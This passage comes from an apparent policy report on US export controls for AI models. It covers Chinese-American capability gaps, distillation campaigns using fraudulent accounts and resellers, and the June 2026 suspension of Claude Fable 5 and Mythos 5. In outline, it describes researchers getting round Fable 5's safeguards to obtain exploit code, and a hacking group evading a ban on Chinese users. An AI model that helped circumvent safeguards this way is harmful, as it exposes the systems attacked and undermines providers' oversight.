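so a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fits the scores to the results and converts them to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. In May 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The difference multiplies the odds by

$$10^{460/400} \approx 14$$

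On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7 percent of the time. CAISI found that V4 Pro was at the level of GPT-5, an American model that OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI's estimate seems more reliable, because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and some of them were private, so developers could not easily have prepared for them. On one public set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of rewriting programs in other languages, the scores were 44 and 78. A different choice of private tests would no doubt have moved CAISI's estimate by a month or two.

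Comparisons of raw scores have the same problem. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3 percent behind the American ones, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The figure came from LiveBench, a public ranking on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. When leading models all score near the top of a test, a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in how well they do harder work.

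CAISI's July assessment found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from the previous December, in overall ability. In hacking, it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. That makes the gap about six months overall and about four in hacking. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in hacking, down from six to ten in its 2025 tests. In November, Barry measured GLM-5.3 for the research group Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gave a figure for the overall gap for the best Chinese models, most of which are open-weight.

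| Date in 2026 | Source | Models measured | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8, overall |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 overall, about 4 in hacking |
| July | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7, in hacking |
| November | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7, in hacking |
| December | 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese models | About 6.5, overall |

The estimates use different tests and measure different models, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. A model that matches one from four months ago can also still be far behind the best model at the time. On a test of building attacks from known browser flaws, GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57 percent.

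The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it in a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The assessment did not express its lag in months. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying, and Moonshot had promised to publish the weights within days.

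The gap could also grow again. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap might reach nine months as Chinese companies lost access to rented chips and American developers made their models harder to copy. The forecast was based partly on news reports about delayed releases. If it is right, restrictions on access to chips and models would make a control on weights more valuable by holding back Chinese substitutes.

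The value of a half-year lead depends on the purpose of the control. If the United States wants its army and companies to stay ahead of China's, the lead is useful for as long as it lasts, because the Chinese side is working with models about six months behind. If it wants to keep a dangerous ability away from criminals or spies, the lead helps only until a downloadable model has that ability. On hacking tests, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude models from November 2025 and February 2026, both newer than anything GTG-1002 could have used when Anthropic caught it. By the summer of 2026, a similar group could have downloaded a comparable model and run its campaign on its own or rented servers, where Anthropic would not have seen its requests.

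## What can foreign users take away through the service?

Some freely downloadable Chinese models may owe part of their ability to American models whose weights never left the United States. American developers accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling these models, which means collecting millions of their answers through the developers' services and training other models on them. A control on weights does not prevent this, because only text crosses the border.

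### How distillation works

Suppose a laboratory in Singapore has a model that writes good English but poor software. The laboratory prepares 100,000 programming tasks and sends them through an API to a better model, the teacher. It saves the answers, runs each program and discards the ones that fail. Then it trains its own model, the student, on the remaining tasks and answers.

During this training, the software gives the student a task and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and checks what probability the student assigns to the token that the teacher produced next. It then adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the training reduces

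$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $q$ is the student's probability for each token, given everything before it. A token with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6 to the total, and a token with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1, so the biggest corrections come where the student differs most from the teacher. After enough varied examples, the student usually does better on similar tasks that the laboratory never sent.

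A laboratory that had the teacher's weights could learn more from each question than an API customer, because it could read the teacher's probability for every possible next token. The customer usually sees only the token that the software picked. If the teacher gave one token a probability of 60 percent and another 40 percent, the customer would have to pay to ask the same question several times to estimate those probabilities.

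Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A trace can teach a student more than the answer alone. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation is probably why Google's Gemini models quickly stopped showing users their traces. A teacher can also supply tasks and a way to score attempts for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success.

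The student doesn't get the teacher's weights, design or training data. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026), a position paper, criticizes the assumption that a student that matches the teacher's score on one test has also kept the underlying ability. Safeguards are easily lost too. The laboratory training the student chooses questions that the teacher will answer, so the student sees few refusals, and the teacher's separate checking programs stay on the provider's servers.

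Encryption had no equivalent, because encrypted letters don't help anyone write encryption software, and a good method keeps them from revealing the key. If the São Paulo law firm had encrypted a million letters with an American program, it would still have had only the program it started with. Anyone who wanted to copy the product needed the program itself, which an export control on programs at least covered. When someone anonymously posted source code for RC4 in September 1994, which RSA Data Security had kept secret, they had probably worked it out by taking apart a program that contained it.

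### Limits on who may use American models

OpenAI didn't offer its services in mainland China, but many Chinese developers used its API anyway. In June 2024 the company emailed them that it would start blocking API traffic from unsupported countries on July 9. Chinese AI companies soon offered these developers discounts and help switching. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud, said nothing would change for its customers in China.

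In September 2025 Anthropic barred any company that was more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region it didn't serve, such as China. A Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore lost access, even though Anthropic served other customers in Singapore. The São Paulo software company could keep its access unless it had a Chinese majority owner. Anthropic's test for using its models was similar to one in BIS's January 2025 rule on weights, which also depended on where the recipient's parent company was based. BIS had said less than four months earlier that it wouldn't enforce that rule.

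US export rules didn't require these restrictions. The companies wrote them into their own terms, so a customer who got around them broke a contract and perhaps a fraud law, but not the EAR. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic bars use in China because of "legal, regulatory, and security risks". The ownership rule doesn't cover a company with a 49 percent Chinese owner, and it can't be applied to one whose Chinese owner stays hidden.

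Resellers weaken these limits further. A reseller holds accounts with American providers or cloud companies and passes along requests from people the providers would refuse. The customer may appear to be in Japan while the person asking the question is in Hangzhou. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, the network replaced it.

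The encryption download pages of the 1990s had the same weakness. An AI provider can at least close the account later, but a user who is training another model on the answers keeps those already received.

Some resellers also save their customers' conversations and sell them. This is harder to stop because the buyer never contacts the American provider. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the conversations on sale can come from legitimate accounts, which the provider has little reason to suspect.

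### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

OpenAI began raising the subject privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, according to Taipei Times (2026). On February 12, 2026, it sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories. OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions by sending requests through intermediaries, and that employees had written code to collect answers automatically, according to The News International's *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

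On February 23, Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many ordinary business customers exceed. DeepSeek accounted for about 1 percent of the total. Anthropic said that DeepSeek had used Claude partly to grade answers for reinforcement learning and partly to write inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored topics.

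In September, Anthropic reported much larger campaigns in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and said that seven laboratories in China had targeted Claude since February. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* gives the new total for Moonshot. All the figures in the table are Anthropic's.

| Laboratory | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
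|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before February 23, 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Before February 23, 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before February 23, 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | More than 23 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | More than 151 million |

The Alibaba campaign was large even by the standards of a busy API. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens (a guess, to get a sense of scale), the answers came to about 300 billion tokens, or

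$$1.51 \times 10^{8} \times 2{,}000 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}$$

which is slightly more than the one-terabyte file of weights from the earlier example. Alibaba couldn't run Claude with that text, but it could train its Qwen models on it. BIS's 2025 security conditions for foreign data centers wouldn't have prevented this either, since they let operators exceed the output limit if customers used a narrow API. At $25 per million tokens, Anthropic's list price for output from its Opus models, the answers would have cost about $7.5 million. That is very little compared with the cost of developing a frontier model, and someone who uses stolen cards pays less.

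Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly passing its own customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as the work of its Kimi model. According to Free Press Journal, Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 requests this way in ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts. In one, a person whom Anthropic considered likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military asked whether someone tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. If Anthropic is right, an American company read a question that this person had sent to a Chinese service.

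### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic said it attributed each of the February campaigns with high confidence, using internet addresses, details attached to the requests, signs of shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's product plans. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

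This is more detail than companies usually give, but Anthropic holds the underlying records, as it did in the GTG-1002 case. Anthropic also competes with the laboratories it accused and supports export controls on chips. In its February post, it argued that the Chinese companies' progress depended partly on copying and so didn't show that the controls had failed. OpenAI has similar interests. But the accusations come from several companies that compete with each other. Mahmood, an analyst who testified to the House Select Committee in April 2026, listed Google and xAI as having made them too. Toner (2026), a policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told a Senate committee that there was strong evidence of distillation by Chinese companies.

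In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) also accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Some of its dates can't be right. It says that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek had published both models by January 2025, and GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 weren't released until that August and September. DeepSeek later released updated versions under the same names, so the campaign may have lasted longer than the agencies say. The mistake doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it is a reason to be careful with the claims about the other five companies.

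The claim about Kimi K3 is also disputed. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of building the model with answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that AI researchers pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations. The agencies repeated the accusation in September.

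DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. In material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025, it had said that the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but that it hadn't included them deliberately. China's commerce ministry said the agencies' accusations had no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes distillation as an issue that Washington used to bring Congress and the executive branch into line.

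Distillation is ordinary practice. Developers distill their own large models to make cheaper ones, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights for anyone to use, but Anthropic's terms prohibit the distillation it accuses Moonshot of. The fake accounts and stolen cards would be wrong regardless of what the buyer did with the answers.

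### How much ability does distillation transfer?

Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also says that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the answers it was trained on contained little about either. The second claim matters for export controls because a provider can't prevent that kind of transfer just by refusing questions about weapons.

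Independent experiments use much smaller models, and their results vary. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a version of Meta's Llama with 3 billion weights on the work of three commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the small model got less than 1 percent right before this training, about 3 percent after training on questions and final answers alone, and between 52 and 55 percent after training on the commercial models' worked solutions. On a harder set of competition problems, it got 11 percent right after training on final answers and between 12 and 16 percent after training on worked solutions.

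The result on the school problems probably overstates what the student learned. Meta reported a score of about 78 percent for its own chat version of the same small model, so the model likely had much of the ability already and mainly learned to write out its steps. On the harder problems, the worked solutions helped by at most five points. In the experiment, summaries of a model's reasoning also taught the student something, so a provider that shows only a summary makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it.

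*Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a method in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, which APIs usually don't provide in full. The smallest student, with 0.6 billion weights, gained about 4 points on olympiad mathematics. One with 4 billion weights gained nothing, even though it still failed more than half the problems, and one with 8 billion did slightly worse than before. Gains in programming also shrank as the students grew. Alibaba's and Moonshot's large models are far bigger than any of these, so these results are weak evidence of what those companies gained.

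A better teacher seems to help, at least on some tasks. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared students of two Qwen teachers, with 14 billion and 72 billion weights. On tasks where the larger teacher was much better, its students matched or beat the smaller teacher's. On other tasks, at least one student got worse after distillation, and a stronger teacher didn't reliably fix this.

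Model developers tend to see distillation as a useful shortcut that doesn't replace other training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, an American company that also distills, argues that a teacher model's answers mostly give the student model a starting point, and that the big improvements come later from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. It says that Chinese companies could hire experts at home to write the same material, but that distillation is much cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects that the end of distillation would set some laboratories back temporarily, and that independent ones would suffer most because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

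Distillation probably explains part of how Chinese developers stayed within four to eight months of American ones, though nobody outside the companies can say how many months it saved them. A laboratory that is short of chips has the most to gain from another model's finished answers. But distillation still requires chips, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. A distiller also has to wait until the model it copies is on sale, so imitation alone will leave its own model behind the newest American one.

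### What companies and the government have done about it

Providers can make their answers less useful for training. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a feature that keeps users from changing a conversation's history, which some had done to draw out Claude's reasoning. The three agencies also advised companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers.

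That advice could hurt honest customers. A university or government testing office that asks a model 10,000 similar questions looks a lot like a distiller. If the provider quietly gave them worse answers, their test results would be wrong and the testers wouldn't know why.

Export controls are poorly suited to stopping foreign developers from training a student model on an American model's answers. The EAR have not treated a model's ordinary answers as controlled items, and entry 4E091 covered weights. A student model trained abroad on enough American-controlled chips might have come under that entry, but the entry exempted published weights, and Chinese developers publish many of their models.

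In April 2026 Kratsios sent a memo accusing foreign companies, chiefly Chinese ones, of distillation on an industrial scale, and the administration promised a crackdown, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). The same month, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian organizations that use distillation to copy American models, and to consider sanctioning them or adding them to the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The bill would also encourage a center where companies could share information about suspected distillers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun sharing such information with one another.

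The bill had not passed by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged lawmakers to adopt it. According to Zhou, no company had been added to the Entity List for distillation by mid-October. On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report with the Select Committee on China that much of China's apparent progress depended on American models, and recommended penalizing illicit extraction.

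A listing alone might not stop much distillation. It requires a license to send the company an item, such as a chip or a program, but under BIS's cloud opinions an API customer doesn't receive an item. Zhipu was already on the list when, according to the three agencies, it distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. Financial sanctions would go further, because they can forbid Americans to provide any services to a company. But laboratories that use false names already use the service without permission. Losing chips, investors and foreign customers would be a bigger threat to them, and might be enough to change their behavior.

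### Answers that contain controlled information

An AI model's answer can contain technology that needs an export license, even if no one uses the answer to train another model, because a model can give a user knowledge that the user didn't have. This problem didn't arise when a foreigner received an encrypted letter, since encryption adds no technical knowledge to the letter.

The Law Reform Institute tested whether AI models already give users export-controlled information, with help from an expert who had classified items for the State Department. It put plain questions to publicly available models from four leading American developers, without trying to get around their safeguards. Just Security reports that every model produced information that the State Department's rules would likely control in at least one weapons category. The institute didn't build anything to check whether the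 answers were correct, and it kept the categories secret, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. Its own researchers wrote the article and want the government to act, but they conclude only that models can sometimes produce such information.

Suppose an engineer at a São Paulo company that repairs aircraft engines asks a model in Virginia how to cast turbine blades for the hottest part of an engine. BIS requires a license to send some of this technology to any country except Canada. If the model repeats material from a published textbook, no license is necessary, because the EAR don't cover published information. If it produces an unpublished casting process that would give the blades the properties BIS controls, the provider may have sent controlled technology to Brazil without a license.

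It is harder to decide what counts as published when a model combines facts from 50 public papers. Just Security argues that the combination can be new information, and that an answer to one customer isn't a publication. This is reasonable, although the provider's lawyer could reply that a patient engineer could have assembled the same facts in a library. If the model made up a process that doesn't work, the answer arguably isn't controlled technology, but confirming that it doesn't work might require a physical test, such as casting a blade.

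The engineer is outside the United States and so can't be the exporter. Just Security concludes that the exporter is most likely the company that developed the model and gave the engineer access, because that company controls what is sent. In a civil case the government doesn't have to prove that an exporter meant to break the rules, so the company could be liable even if the engineer tricked the model into answering.

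In a 2009 letter, by contrast, BIS said that a cloud provider normally doesn't export the results of a customer's calculation. But that letter concerned computing capacity. A customer who rents a machine to run its own program supplies the technical knowledge itself, whereas the engineer in São Paulo only asked a question and got the casting process from the provider's model. Just Security's view therefore seems stronger for a company that runs its own closed model. Just Security noted that neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on the question.

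A careful provider would still struggle to comply. An expert may need hours to decide whether one technical answer is controlled, but the service has to respond in seconds. The provider would also have to know who is asking. Answering the engineer's Canadian colleague in Toronto may not require a license, while giving the same answer to the engineer in a Seattle hotel room may be a deemed export to Brazil. The same rule affects an AI developer's own foreign staff, who may work with unreleased models that lack the public version's safeguards. Just Security suggests that developers log such use and screen staff, as universities and defense companies already do for controlled research.

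A provider could refuse every technical question that might involve a controlled subject, but it would turn away many students and engineers with lawful questions. The engineer in São Paulo could also ask a Chinese model downloaded to an office computer. The answer might be worse, but it would stay in the building, and no American company would have exported anything.

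## What happened when the United States closed a model to foreign nationals in June 2026?

Before June 2026, American AI companies mostly decided for themselves which foreigners could use their closed models. Anthropic, for example, shut out companies with Chinese majority owners although no export rule required it to. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before letting any foreign national use two of its models. By that night, no American or foreign customer could use either model.

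### The release and the shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic considered the model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. It therefore gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that use the model to repair their own systems. Everyone else got Fable 5, whose classifiers block most requests that look like hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

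Researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of their report, and accounts differ on what happened next. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, relays the account of David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known.

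The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required a license for any export of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement included deemed exports, so it covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. BIS had used the same kind of letter, called an is-informed letter, to stop sales of chips to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic could still sell its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, to the same foreigners.

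Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

### Why Anthropic couldn't screen its users

Anthropic had one evening to find a check that would satisfy officials who were threatening to prosecute it. By comparison, the State Department approved Netscape's questions for people downloading strong encryption in the 1990s after months of negotiation.

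A provider also has little information about its users' nationality. An email address, a payment card and an internet address may show roughly where a user is, but not which passport she holds. The order barred an engineer from India working in Seattle on a temporary visa but not a colleague with a green card, and their requests would have looked the same to the provider.

Many requests reach a model indirectly. A company may build a model into its sales software or coding tools, so that hundreds of employees send questions through one account. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to trace every internal tool that could call either model and to find out which foreign employees could reach the models through those tools. To keep serving Americans lawfully, Anthropic would have needed every business customer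 to do this work first.

The provider of a remote service can cut off a foreigner who lied to get access, which was impossible once someone had downloaded PGP. That is a good reason for officials to accept imperfect screening of remote services, and with more notice they might have agreed on a screening method. Without one, Anthropic's only safe option was to cut everyone off from Fable 5, including Americans. In 1996, by contrast, Americans could still buy a boxed copy of Netscape's 128-bit browser.

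Restricting access by nationality was also an odd way to deal with a bypass, because the order didn't cover American criminals, who could use the same method as foreign ones. Export law gives Commerce power over transfers abroad and to foreigners, so that was the kind of restriction it could write. The shutdown also stopped American criminals, but only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users.

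### Did the shutdown keep a dangerous ability from anyone?

Anthropic later tested other models on the Amazon researchers' examples and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If so, a foreign hacker who lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 could have done the same work with a model that was still on sale. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

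These tests cover only the results in one report. Anthropic says the method exposed none of the model's unusual hacking ability, but it had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government published no assessment of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said the job belonged to another part of the Commerce Department and mentioned CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

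Part of the disagreement was about what should justify a control. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a sensitive ability, even if other available models have it too. BIS applied the first standard in January 2025, when it exempted closed models no better than the best published one, and Anthropic's defense relied on it as well. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the second too easily, because no one can take back an ability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late.

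That argument is stronger for weights than for remote access. Nobody can recall a downloaded file, but Anthropic ended all use of Fable 5 in an evening. Officials could therefore more safely wait for better evidence about a remote model. Some risk remains, because a user who has found a flaw in a bank's software keeps that knowledge after losing access to the model.

Worry about Chinese access to Mythos may also have played a part. Semafor had reported that American officials were concerned that Anthropic had given the model to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, and adds that Anthropic said officials had never raised this with it. This worry would explain a ban on foreigners better than the bypass does, but there is little public evidence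 for it.

### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On June 26, Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the restriction on Fable 5. For a few days, approved organizations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while no customer could use Fable 5. This made some sense because the government had a list of who was using Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was for the general public.

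On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 returned for customers worldwide on July 1.

Anthropic's June 30 timeline gives July 1 as the date of Fable 5's return and describes no nationality checks. An earlier report, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 Returns With Nationality Controls*, said that the model had returned with such checks on about June 18. But Anthropic's status page still listed both models as suspended on June 22, and that day Tech Jacks Solutions withdrew another article claiming that Fable 5 was back. After the June 26 letter, an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company was still working to make Fable 5 available again (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

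| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | Anthropic's customers generally | A few Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| From July 1 | Customers worldwide | Approved US institutions, with talks about adding others |

Lutnick withdrew the order after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to important new models and computing power to test them. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99 percent of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier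 also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and within days some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

The government kept some influence over access after the license requirement ended. Anthropic said on June 30 that it was still coordinating with officials to extend Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for bringing it back and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

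### Is access to a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it before. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for particular transfers if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Both powers cover exports, re-exports and transfers, so neither applies unless letting someone use a model counts as one of these.

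The government's legal case was strongest for restricting Anthropic's foreign engineers. Closed weights are unpublished technical information, so letting a foreign employee in San Francisco handle them is probably a deemed export. Rozenshtein, a law professor, calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control law. He adds that barring these employees could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted these employees for Mythos 5.

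Customers never receive the weights, so to bar foreign nationals, Lutnick had to treat the model as a controlled item and its use over the internet as a release of that item. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes both claims as novel. BIS's three advisory opinions on cloud computing, which supported the opposite conclusion, were still on its website. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some item, and Lutnick didn't identify the item that Fable 5 was required for. The definition lists "models" as a form technology can take, but it has done so since at least 1996, long before Claude existed.

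The control-list entry for weights, 4E091, would not have helped Lutnick with customers, since it applied only when weights moved.

Rozenshtein thought the government's legal authority "plausible" when he wrote on June 15, before Bloomberg published the letter. He argued that the government could reach customers because a model's answer may itself be an export if it contains information necessary for developing or using controlled hacking tools. That would justify blocking those answers. To justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, even a contract summary, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Rozenshtein also thought it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export at all. He noted that in January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act,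 a bill to extend export controls to such use, because existing law had not traditionally covered it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. For a foreigner inside the United States, the EAR count only a "release" of technology or source code as an export. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that theoretical access to technology isn't one. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets text back, without seeing the model's weights, source code or design.

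According to the essay, Commerce will probably answer that customers can copy part of a model's ability through distillation. The essay argues that BIS doesn't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can work backward from it to something like the source code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answer one. The comparison has a limit, because emailing object code to São Paulo is still an export, but an API customer there doesn't receive the object code or any other part of the model.

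The essay also suggests that the EAR's exemption for published software might cover a model that so many people could use. This argument for Anthropic seems weaker, because if giving customers access to Fable 5 didn't release the model to them, it is hard to say that the same access published it.

Section 744.22 is also a poor basis for a worldwide ban. It concerns military intelligence in a handful of countries, while Lutnick's order covered even a Canadian programmer in Toronto. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking ability gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but says that requiring a license for every foreigner on that basis has no precedent. Commerce could correctly reply that a Chinese agency would not open an account under its own name, and that GTG-1002, the group Anthropic caught using Claude for espionage in 2025, got around a ban on Chinese users. But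 such a group could also get around Lutnick's order by pretending to be American.

On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said section 4817 required (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They also asked whether other companies' models had the same ability and whether he had judged them all by the same standard. Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters didn't need one. He may be right about letters under section 744.22, but that doesn't obviously settle what section 4817 requires.

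The Treasury's sanctions powers may not be a better tool, although sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services. According to the Harvard essay, the sanctions statute bars the government from restricting "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

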